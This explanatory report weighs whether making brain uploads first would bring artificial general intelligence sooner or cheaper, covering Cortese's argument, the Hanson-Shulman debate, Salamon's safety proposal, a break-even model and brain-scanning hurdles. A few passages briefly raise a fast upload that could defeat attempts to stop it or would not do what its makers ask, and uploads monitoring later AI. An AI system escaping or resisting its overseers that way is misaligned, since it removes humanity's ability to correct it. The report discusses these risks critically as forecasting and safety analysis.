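# Would brain uploads bring artificial general intelligence sooner? How to judge the claim

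## Uploads, artificial general intelligence and the two routes compared

An upload, or whole-brain emulation (WBE), is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that has human-level ability across cognitive tasks and is not a copy of a brain. Nobody has made an upload, but some writers have argued that making one is the quickest way to AGI. They reason that an uploaded researcher could think faster than a living one and work in many copies. Franco Cortese put the case most fully in 2013 in *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival.

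The claim compares two routes. On the direct route, developers build AGI without making an upload first. On the upload route, they make an upload and set it to work on AGI. Which route is better depends on a few dates, speeds and costs, most of them very uncertain, and on whether "better" means earlier or cheaper.

### What an upload is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the definition the field still uses. An emulation is a software model built from a detailed scan of a particular brain's structure, so faithful that on suitable hardware it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

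The word "emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation". Suppose a system has an internal state x that changes from moment to moment under a rule f, given inputs I, and that it produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second program simulates the system if, from a similar starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the original's. It emulates the system if its rule of change is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until two runs diverge, and no model of a brain could meet the first condition for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in a living brain. Such a model has to do something the person might have done, but it need not predict what the person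 will do next.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If such a model did useful research, that would count as an achievement of the direct route, because the model is ordinary AI trained to imitate a person.

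Sandberg and Bostrom list three capabilities that an upload requires.

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it up and image the pieces. Participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap mostly thought that a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) would do.
2. **Translation.** Software aligns the images, traces each neuron, finds the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another) and estimates properties such as their strength. A mathematical model of neural activity then turns this inventory into something that can run.
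3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings. It needs enough memory to hold the model, enough processing power to update it and fast enough links between its processors.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that describing the wiring of a human brain would take about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, that comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits.

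Translation is harder than it sounds, because a map of the connections does not by itself reveal how the neurons behave. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues count recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability. The memo similarly separates reading out a particular brain's wiring from learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. The rules of change matter a great deal for the upload route. A model with its connection strengths frozen might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would make a poor researcher because it could not learn or form new memories.

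Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible levels of success in brain emulation. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity without being anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A "social role-fit" emulation can do all the tasks of some human job. The upload route needs an emulation that can do AI research, and the obvious way to get one is to emulate an individual who already does it, since a generic emulation would have to be educated first. The ranking also includes levels for consciousness and personal identity, but the upload route does not depend on either, because a program that does the researcher's work is enough.

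Generic brain simulations, which modellers assemble from what is known about a species, are easy to mistake for uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues describe feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics processors that approach the scale of a human brain, using simplified neurons. The wiring in these simulations isn't copied from an actual person, so they contain nobody's memories or training. News that a supercomputer has simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains is therefore weak evidence that an upload is near.

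The other is AI that borrows ideas from the brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a study guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, treats the difference as a matter of degree: copying the brain very closely gives an emulation, while using a few key insights about brains may give an AI quite unlike a human. Today's AI systems are far closer to the second. They run on artificial "neural networks", but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes their architectures as fundamentally different from models of real brains, despite the shared vocabulary.

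### AGI and the intelligence explosion

The term AGI has never had an agreed meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with first using it in 1997 and Shane Legg with coining it again independently in 2001. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring progress by testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gave GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, a score of 57%.

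Both approaches judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. A good enough upload would therefore count as AGI, so by definition AGI could not come later than such an upload. Cortese saw the problem and stipulated that AGI excludes anything based on the human or mammalian nervous system. Taken literally, that wording might also exclude artificial neural networks, which are loosely modelled on nerve cells and are the direct route's main method. Excluding only copies of a brain avoids this.

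The date also depends on how high the bar is set. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, and years might separate the two. The bar should be the same for both routes. It is easy to use different ones by mistake because, as the 2026 memo points out, expert timelines for human brain emulation generally concern running a brain for a few seconds, which is a much lower bar than an emulation that can work as a researcher.

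AGI also differs from an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in machine intelligence that occurs when machines design better successors. The idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design even better ones, and so on.

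*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis, identifies what the argument assumes. Intelligence has to be comparable between systems. Each machine has to actually do what it is capable of, which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop. And someone has to make the initial step from human-level machines to machines that exceed humans.

Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", in which the machines get faster but not necessarily cleverer. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers are then twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop the process well before that.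 Either explosion could in principle happen without the other. An upload's most obvious advantage is speed, but a person who thinks a thousand times faster is no cleverer. Good's loop would begin when that person, or a team of copies, designed a better mind.

### Computing speed, price and subjective time

Older writing on this subject measures computer speed in instructions per second, usually in millions (MIPS), where an instruction is one basic command to a processor. Newer writing uses floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which counts arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, warns that there is no reliable way to convert between them. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the two rise together across historical machines, but the ratio between them varied by a factor of a hundred or more. An old estimate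 of the brain in MIPS and a new one in FLOP/s can therefore look further apart, or closer together, than they are.

Total computing speed is the number of operations per second that one project can use, regardless of cost. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar. The two measures can rank the same machines in opposite order, as prices from 2008 show. Sandberg and Bostrom put that year's fastest supercomputer at 1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for about $100 million. They also mention a figure of $0.20 per gigaFLOP/s (10⁹ FLOP/s) for consumer graphics chips, but note that people disputed it. At that price, a hypothetical $200 graphics card compares with the supercomputer as follows.

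| Machine | Total speed | Price | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer, 2008 | 1,000,000 gigaFLOP/s | $100 million | 0.01 gigaFLOP/s |
| Graphics card | 1,000 gigaFLOP/s | $200 | 5 gigaFLOP/s |

The supercomputer is 1,000 times as fast as the card, but the card provides 500 times as much speed per dollar. If an upload needed 1 petaFLOP/s to think at human speed, the supercomputer could run it in real time, while the card, even with enough memory, would take nearly 17 minutes to simulate each second of thought. A thousand cards, costing $200,000, would in theory match the supercomputer's speed. But they would have to exchange data constantly, and Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between processors, more than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal-sized brains.

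Subjective time is time as the upload would experience it, and the subjective speed-up is how many seconds of thought it has per second of clock time. Sotala observes that a mind running even 10% faster gains more than a month over a year.

Extra processors speed up only the parts of a computation that can run in parallel, because other steps have to wait for earlier ones. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the speed-up from n processors as 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If f is 95%, a thousand processors make the program only about 20 times faster. The brain does a great deal in parallel, so f may be high for an upload, but nobody knows how high. In 1965, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", even though electronic pulses might come a million times faster than the brain's.

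When an upload can't be run any faster, spare hardware can run copies of it. Ten uploads at normal speed and one at ten times normal speed both do ten years of thinking per calendar year. The fast upload is more useful when each step of the research depends on the last, and the ten copies do as well only if they can split up the problem.

### Sooner, or cheaper?

Cortese's essay proposes that uploads may yield AGI "faster or more efficiently per unit of effort or funding". People often confuse these two claims, one about when AGI would arrive and the other about how much effort or funding it would take.

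Take the date first. Suppose the direct route needs N more years, that the first useful upload arrives after U years, and that from then on uploads make AGI research go m times as fast. If ordinary AI research carries on in the meantime, the upload route delivers AGI after

U + (N − U)/m years.

With N = 20, U = 15 and m = 10, AGI arrives after 15.5 years, 4.5 years sooner than without uploads. (These numbers and the dollar figures below are invented.) The formula applies only if U is smaller than N, because an upload that arrives in year 25 cannot bring forward an AGI that arrived in year 20.

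If AGI research costs $50 billion a year with or without uploads, the direct route costs $1,000 billion over 20 years. The upload route takes fifteen and a half years, so its AGI research costs $775 billion. If developing the upload costs another $300 billion, the total is $1,075 billion, and the upload route reaches AGI sooner but is more expensive. If the upload costs only $100 billion, the upload route would be both faster and cheaper.

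The opposite result is also possible. Suppose a funder stops all direct work and spends $10 billion a year for 25 years on making an upload. The upload then does 20 years' worth of AGI research in two years, for $100 billion. The total is $350 billion, about a third of the direct route's cost, but AGI arrives seven years later than it would have by that route. Someone who calls the upload route "easier" could mean either outcome, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

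Testing Cortese's argument therefore takes several estimates:

1. the year in which someone could first emulate a human brain well enough for it to do research (U);
2. how fast that upload would run, and what each hour of its work would cost;
3. whether total computing speed or price-performance is the better guide to when the necessary hardware will exist;
4. how much faster AGI research would go with uploads working on it (m), given that experiments and chip factories do not speed up along with the researchers;
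5. how much brain research could help AI before any upload exists, which would shorten N even if nobody ever finished an upload;
6. how long the direct route will take without uploads (N).

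## The argument for making an upload first

Cortese does not number the steps of his argument, but his essay for the Lifeboat Foundation contains five premises and a conclusion.

1. Supercomputers already match common estimates of the computing speed a human brain needs.
2. People can copy a brain without understanding how it produces a mind. If a program reproduces the low-level parts, such as neurons, accurately enough, the mind will come with them. Cortese calls this blind replication.
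3. An upload therefore has to wait only for progress in neurobiology. AGI has to wait for new software, because nobody yet knows how to design a mind.
4. An upload would think about a million times faster than a living person.
5. It could also copy itself and edit itself.
6. An upload that sets to work on AGI will therefore finish sooner than living researchers would.

Cortese concludes that total computing speed may be a better sign of an approaching intelligence explosion than price-performance, since a well-funded project can buy a fast machine years before such machines become cheap. Cortese also concludes that the upload route may be easier than the direct one.

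In *Is Price-Performance the Wrong Measure for a Coming Intelligence-Explosion?*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies dated 30 May 2013, Cortese (2013) wrote that an upload "may be possible today" and called uploading "independent" of better software. The Lifeboat version has "quite soon" instead of today, on condition that neuroscientists can model the brain's low-level parts accurately, and calls uploading only "relatively" independent. This weaker wording is easier to defend, so it is the one worth testing.

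### How well the premises hold together

The hardware premise relies on estimates by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI writer J. Storrs Hall. Cortese gives Kurzweil's figure as 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second and Moravec's as 100,000 MIPS, which is 10¹¹ instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one calculation, Kurzweil's figure is 200,000 times Moravec's. Estimates that far apart give little reason to think the true requirement lies between them, so a machine that exceeds both could still be far too slow. Kurzweil expected that $1,000 would first buy enough speed in about 2019, but Cortese argues that a wealthy person could pay for the same speed straight away.

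His case for blind replication is that the brain already exists. Someone who finds an unfamiliar device can copy it by putting the same parts in the same arrangement. To improve the device, they would need to know how a change in one part affects all the others. Someone copying a brain can also work at the easiest scale, since a single neuron is simpler to model than a whole brain region.

If neuroscientists can model the parts well enough, making an upload depends on knowledge of neurons, while building AGI directly depends on knowledge of how to build minds. That difference doesn't show that the knowledge of neurons will come first, as a reader with the username p1esk (2013) objected in the comments on Cortese's essay. At the time, AI researchers had Watson, IBM's question-answering system. The Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt to simulate brain tissue, had a model of about 100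 cortical columns (small repeating units of the brain's outer layer). Nobody had emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. On that record, AI was ahead. Comparing leading projects is a crude way to forecast, because either field could speed up or stall, but Cortese offers no better comparison. He acknowledges that his conclusion about computing speed holds only if an upload comes before AGI.

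Robin Hanson, an economist who has written a book about a world of uploads, gives a reason to expect uploads before human-level AI. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that at past rates of progress the usual AI methods would take centuries to reach human level, while uploads would probably arrive within about one century. His argument assumes that AI progress would continue at its past rate, which it has not done.

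An upload made by blind replication would find it hard to plan edits to itself, because if nobody understands how the parts make a mind, nobody can predict what a change to them will do. Cortese proposes trial and error. The upload would copy itself, alter the copy and see what happens, and it could reverse any change that turned out badly. He thinks boosting what neurons already do, for instance by adding synapses, would be easier than creating wholly new mental faculties.

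The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was less hopeful in a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He expected brains to be hard to modify without superhuman intelligence, and thought that uploads who seemed fine at first might slowly go insane. An edit that takes twenty subjective years to do its damage would be much slower to detect by trial and error than one that wrecks the copy immediately, although a fast upload could run through those years quickly.

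The upload's speed doesn't raise the same difficulty for the argument's logic, and Cortese relies on it most. He writes that even an upload finished just one week before AGI would have 1,750 subjective years to build AGI itself. That figure is an arithmetic error, and correcting it makes his claim more dramatic. At his own rate of 250 subjective years per hour, a week would contain 42,000 subjective years, and a speed-up of exactly a million would give about 19,000.

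Thousands of years of thought are worth less if one mind does all of it. Lloyd Cloer, who commented in the same thread as p1esk, doubted that a lone superfast intelligence would achieve much, because human progress has come from millions of people sharing ideas. Copies of the upload would help, but they would all start with the same training and blind spots. p1esk also asked why an upload would want to do anything its makers asked. A project could reduce that problem by scanning a researcher who already wanted to build AGI, but the upload might feel differently after a subjective century of work.

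Cortese did not think the project was a good idea. A single upload with such a head start could defeat attempts to stop it, which would let one person decide the fate of humanity. He judged that this added danger outweighs whatever safety an earlier AGI might bring by reducing other risks. In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that the safest course is to keep humans and AGI roughly equal by raising human intelligence between rounds of AI self-improvement. Running one very fast person on a supercomputer would do nearly the opposite. His view of whether the project is a good idea does not affect the forecast, and he notes that people can accept his premises and still disagree about whether the outcome would be good.

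### Shulman's question to Hanson

The idea that uploads would go on to build AGI is older than Cortese's essay. On 22 November 2008, during the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson posted a scenario in which investors race to make uploads and then sell their labour. Uploads would take over most of the economy and look for ways to redesign minds. They would find the easy improvements first, and Hanson expected the rest to be very hard, based on his experience of AI research. He deliberately left other kinds of machine intelligence out of the scenario.

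Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, asked when hand-coded AI, which researchers write themselves, would come into it. In his example, Hanson could study the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours of clock time, and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a human. Shulman asked whether Hanson would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month.

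Fitting a century of study into eight hours takes a speed-up of about 110,000 times. A million copies running at a thousand times human speed would do a billion months of thinking, or about 83 million years, in one month. If computing needs rise in proportion to speed, that month of research would take about 9,000 times as much hardware as the eight hours of study. Shulman asked whether that much thinking would be enough to produce AGI and did not try to show that it would. But anyone who answers "no" has to name something AGI requires that thinking alone can't supply, such as experiments or more computer chips.

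He added that researchers could experiment on working uploads to learn exactly how human minds work, and use what they learned to design an AI. On this view, people who copied a brain without understanding it could soon come to understand it. An upload would be far more convenient to experiment on than a living brain, though there are ethical objections to treating a person as a laboratory animal.

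In a guest post on the same day, Shulman modelled how uploads might improve the software that runs them. Let s be the research done so far, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware the project has, and e the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Each improvement in the software raises e, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who make further improvements. The pace of research then depends on how quickly e rises with s, the stock of research. If e rises in direct proportion to s, the stock doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals ten times shorter. A doubling time of two years becomes about ten weeks. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

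Shulman expected a government's server farms to have enough computing capacity to set off explosive growth. He pointed out that with only thousands of human researchers, the project would still be making good progress on the software just before uploads became cheaper than staff, and that it could then replace those researchers with millions of uploads. The model most naturally fits work on improving upload software. Applying it to AGI requires assuming that the larger workforce would be as useful on a different problem.

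Hanson objected that profits from uploads would give a project no special ability to find further improvements, since others with money can also invest in research. He expected secrets to leak, and found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. Shulman replied that the leader would have expert researchers whom its rivals could not buy, and who would cost less to run than human experts cost to hire. Much of this disagreement was about which project would win, which is only loosely related to when AGI would arrive. Leaks might bring that date forward, because every project could then use each improvement.

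The debate counts against Cortese's view of who would pay for an upload. He thought that governments and companies would avoid blind replication unless a rival had already started, because they could not vouch for the result, patent it or tune it for profit. That left wealthy individuals as the likely funders. Hanson estimated that exclusive rights to an upload cheaper than most human workers would be worth many trillions of dollars, and that dozens of groups would try once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. A buyer who wants a cheap, competent worker may not care whether anyone understands how it works.

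### Salamon's four thousand years

In 2011 Shulman returned to the subject with Anna Salamon, then his colleague at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Salamon presented their joint work at AGI-11, a conference on AGI. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists the talk for 4 August, nearly two years before Cortese's essay, but MIRI (2014) released the transcript after the essay, on 31 January 2014.

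Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, argued that a world with uploads would soon change, because if human researchers can design AGI, simulated humans can design it faster. Her main concern was how the uploads would use their extra time. She imagined an arms race whose leader is four years ahead, her estimate of the United States' lead with the nuclear bomb. If the leader makes uploads first and has the hardware to run them a thousand times faster than people, the uploads would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. She also mentioned a hundredfold speed-up, which would give them four hundred.

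The lead is still four calendar years. If the uploads spend all of it on safety, AGI comes no sooner than it otherwise would, and perhaps later. Salamon and Cortese start from the same multiplication, but she wants to use the resulting time for caution, while he expects the upload to use it to reach AGI first. So the four thousand years are not evidence that the upload route is quicker, and a project could not use the same years for both purposes.

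In her abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon gave three ways uploads might make AGI safer. Developers could use existing knowledge of human psychology to choose whom to scan and to design institutions for uploads. Uploads running fast and in many copies could monitor later, less humanlike AGI systems. Uploads would also have a lot of thinking time per unit of computing power, which would favour theoretical understanding over brute force.

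The shortage of computing power relative to thought may be good for safety, but it would hinder anyone trying to build AGI quickly. To an upload running a thousand times faster than a person, a one-day computer experiment would seem to take nearly three years. If AGI needs many large experiments and little theory, the uploads would spend most of their subjective lives waiting for results.

Salamon also cited an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the vast majority of workshop participants thought uploads would allow a safer transition to AGI. She gave no figures, and the participants were not a random sample. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* instead rates the safety case as weak because uploads are not obviously more trustworthy than AI.

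She was least sure whether anyone could make uploads come first. Uploads need hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (the mathematical modelling of how brains process information), and she thought the last would probably be the bottleneck. More funding might speed up that work, but advances in any of the three would also speed up AI that borrows from the brain. She also suggested that a partly controlled AGI might make the first uploads, which would then help to build a more sophisticated AGI. In that case, uploads could not make the first AGI arrive sooner.

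### A break-even test

Neither Cortese nor Salamon works out how large a speed-up would make up for the effort of making an upload. The test below is this report's own. It extends the earlier formula for the date of AGI by accounting for the AGI research that people give up to make the upload.

Suppose the direct route to AGI takes W years (the N of the earlier formula) and the upload arrives in year U. Until then, making the upload diverts a share f of the effort that would otherwise go into AGI. Afterwards, everyone returns to AGI research, and the upload's help raises its speed to 1 + g times the old rate, so research goes twice as fast if g is 1.

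Measure research by the time it would take at the old rate, so that AGI requires W years of it. By year U, developers on the upload route have done (1 − f)U years of this research. The amount left is

W − (1 − f)U = (W − U) + fU

and at the faster rate it takes

((W − U) + fU)/(1 + g) years.

The direct route would need W − U more years from the same date. The upload route wins if it needs fewer, and multiplying out gives

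g(W − U) > fU

The left side is the extra research that the upload makes possible between its arrival and the date when AGI would have come anyway, and the right side is the research lost while people were making the upload. The time saved is (g(W − U) − fU)/(1 + g) years, which is less than W − U however large g is.

If W = 20, U = 10 and f = 0.2 (all invented numbers), the developers lose two years' worth of AGI research and have ten years to make it up. For AGI to arrive sooner, the upload has to speed up research by more than a fifth (g > 0.2). AGI arrives after 16 years if the upload doubles the rate of research, and after 11.2 years if it makes research ten times as fast.

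The test gets much harder to pass as the upload's arrival approaches that of AGI. With W and f unchanged:

| Upload arrives | g must exceed | Most time it could save |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.07 | 15 years |
| Year 10 | 0.2 | 10 years |
| Year 15 | 0.6 | 5 years |
| Year 19 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| One week before AGI | about 210 | 1 week |

The bottom row shows Cortese's case. Giving up a fifth of AGI research for almost 20 years means losing nearly four years' worth of it, or about 209 weeks, and the upload would have only one week to make up the loss. Even an unlimited speed-up could not bring AGI forward by more than that week.

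Speeding up one mind a million-fold may not raise g above 210, because g describes the research of the whole field. Suppose 10,000 people are working on AGI. One upload at a million times human speed adds the equivalent of a million researchers, which is 100 times the existing workforce. That makes g = 100, so the upload route is slower. With ten such copies, g is 1,000 and the upload route brings AGI about five and a half days sooner. Both results assume that a year of an upload's thinking advances research as much as a year of a person's work.

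Cortese's case of a wealthy individual suggests a more favourable reading, because the share f counts only effort taken away from AGI research. If a rich person hires neurobiologists who would never have worked on AI, f is close to zero and almost any speed-up makes the upload route quicker. The claim about the single week is then correct, but AGI still arrives at most one week sooner, and bringing it forward by years would require an upload years earlier.

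The test assumes that any year of research can replace any other. If the last stage of building AGI is mostly experiments that must run one after another, g may stay small no matter how many uploads there are or how fast they think. The test also assumes that brain research contributes nothing to AI along the way, but Salamon's point about shared inputs suggests that it would contribute something. The direct route would then lose less than fU to the upload project, and brain research might shorten the direct route as well.

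It also assumes that g reaches its full value on the day the upload arrives. James Miller, who also contributed to the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, thought the first upload would probably run slowly, perhaps taking ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Such an upload would be a historic achievement but almost useless as a researcher. U marks the arrival of the first useful upload, which could come well after the first upload.

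W and g also depend on what other machines can do. If AI systems already do much of the AGI research when the upload arrives, it has to speed up their work as well as people's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that uploads are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If that is right, g might never rise much above zero. According to the memo, most of the value of early investment comes from a scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. A moratorium would make W larger, and even a modest g can pass the test if W is large enough.

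The last simplification is that the upload is certain to arrive on time. In the earlier example (W = 20, U = 10 and f = 0.2), if an upload would double the rate of research, a successful project brings AGI four years sooner. If the project has produced nothing by year 10 and everyone returns to the direct route, AGI comes two years late. On average, the attempt brings AGI forward only if its chance of success is better than one in three.

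## How soon a human brain could be emulated

The break-even test depends heavily on U, the date of the first useful upload. Cortese expected an early date because he thought people could copy a brain without understanding it. He was right that scanning a brain and tracing its wiring take hardly any theory of how minds work, though they take a great deal of equipment, money and labour. But turning the result into a running program takes detailed knowledge of how neurons behave and change, and researchers don't yet know enough to emulate even a worm.

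### Scanning

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, and its finest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across. Nearly all existing wiring maps come from electron microscopy, which forms images with electrons instead of light and easily resolves details of 10 nanometres. Technicians set the preserved brain in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, which the microscope images one by one. This process destroys the brain, so if researchers later find that they failed to record something important, they can't scan the same person again.

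In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. That is 100 microscope-years for roughly 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rate it would take 240,000 microscope-years, or ten years with 24,000 microscopes. Schons puts the cost of a first human wiring map at about $100 billion at current equipment prices, even if software does nearly all the tracing. Later maps would cost tens of billions each, since the project would already own the microscopes.

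The images would also be hard to store. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) puts the world's storage capacity in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes. The finished wiring map, at about 2 petabytes, would be roughly a millionth the size of the images. A project could in theory trace each block of tissue and then delete its images, but it could not correct its mistakes afterwards.

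Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can see the synapses. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells it by up to about 20 times in each direction. At 20 times, the volume grows 8,000-fold, so a human brain would become 9,600 litres of gel, all of which needs imaging. But the method can also show chemistry, because fluorescent labels can pick out particular proteins, such as receptors that look alike in an electron microscope's grey images.

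LICONN, the most advanced expansion method for tracing densely packed neurons, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of tissue, measured before expansion, on a standard microscope. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Light microscopes 56 times as fast already exist, but their resolution is too coarse for tracing. A microscope that combined their speed with LICONN's resolution would reduce the figure to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, 16,000 such microscopes would cost $4 billion and could finish in a year, but nobody has built one. Labelling more proteins may also take several rounds of staining and imaging, each adding time and cost.

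### Tracing and proofreading

Software next has to follow every neuron from one image to the next. It sometimes wrongly breaks one neuron into several pieces (a split) or joins parts of different neurons (a merge), so people then proofread the result. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the labour for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain at 33 person-years. With about 140,000 neurons and 2,000 working hours in a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron.

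Mammalian neurons are bigger and have more branches. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to proofread, according to Schons. If human neurons took 40 hours each, a human brain would need about 1.7 billion person-years of proofreading. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would still leave 21 million person-years. Software would have to improve about another thousandfold before even a very large organisation could do the work.

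Schons reports that many experts expect to automate the proofreading of brain maps almost completely in the near term. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, which would make split and merge errors much easier to detect. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for small animals. For a human map to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

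Current human data are a long way from that. The largest human sample imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 cells, and proofreaders had finished 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their paper. MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research cites an estimate that a complete map of the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

### Why a wiring map does not run

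A wiring map lists which neurons connect and at how many points. To simulate them, a modeller also needs equations for what each neuron does with its inputs. The usual starting point is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model. For neuron i,

τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + R Iᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, Iᵢ the current coming in, R the resistance of the cell's membrane and τ the time over which voltage leaks away. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and it sends a pulse to each neuron it connects to. The pulse from neuron j to neuron i has strength wᵢⱼ.

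None of these values is in the wiring map. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the fly's brain by filling the gaps as simply as they could. They gave every neuron the same threshold, resistance and leak time, and set the strength of each connection to

wᵢⱼ = c × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had guessed the sign from the microscope images. As Mineault explains, c is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team chose by trial and error. The map supplied only the counts.

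A more realistic neuron model can easily have 50,000 adjustable values, and many different settings may fit the same data. Recordings of living neurons help narrow down the settings, especially if researchers also switch individual cells on and off and watch what happens. But nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Schons thinks robust whole-brain recording in mice might not come until late this century, if at all. So for human brains, researchers will have to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

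Learning is harder still to emulate. Neurons fire within milliseconds, and biophysicists understand that process fairly well. Synapses grow stronger or weaker over seconds, minutes or hours, and neurons form new connections and lose old ones over days and weeks. These slower changes involve more molecular machinery, and researchers know less about them. A scan captures each synapse only once, after death, so it can't show how that synapse would have changed. A map of the wiring isn't enough to predict learning either, since benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair memory formation without changing the wiring much.

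An upload with fixed synapses could hold a thought only while the neurons involved kept firing, so by the afternoon it would have forgotten an experiment that failed that morning. It could write notes, but it would have to work out what they meant each time it read them. Language models also run with fixed weights, but they still do useful research because they can draw on all of a long text at every step. A brain has no equivalent store and has to change its synapses to form lasting memories.

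### Does copying blindly mean copying everything?

Someone who copies a brain without knowing which details matter may have to copy them all. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum makes a version of this objection in *Everything and More* (2022). In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom call for a model with all the relevant properties of a brain, and Mandelbaum asks which properties those are. If the wiring is enough, emulation is an extremely difficult engineering job but looks feasible. If the chemistry matters too, the way forward is much less clear, and he thinks copying a brain molecule by molecule would require too much information to be feasible by the 2060s.

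Sandberg and Bostrom reply in the roadmap by distinguishing knowing what the parts of a brain do from knowing why the whole can think. An emulation needs a list of the parts and the local rules for how they change from moment to moment, and a project might obtain both without learning how they produce intelligence. The roadmap also relies on "scale separation", the idea that detail below some level doesn't affect what happens above it. In the same way, a programmer can emulate an old computer from its logic gates without modelling the electrons in its wires.

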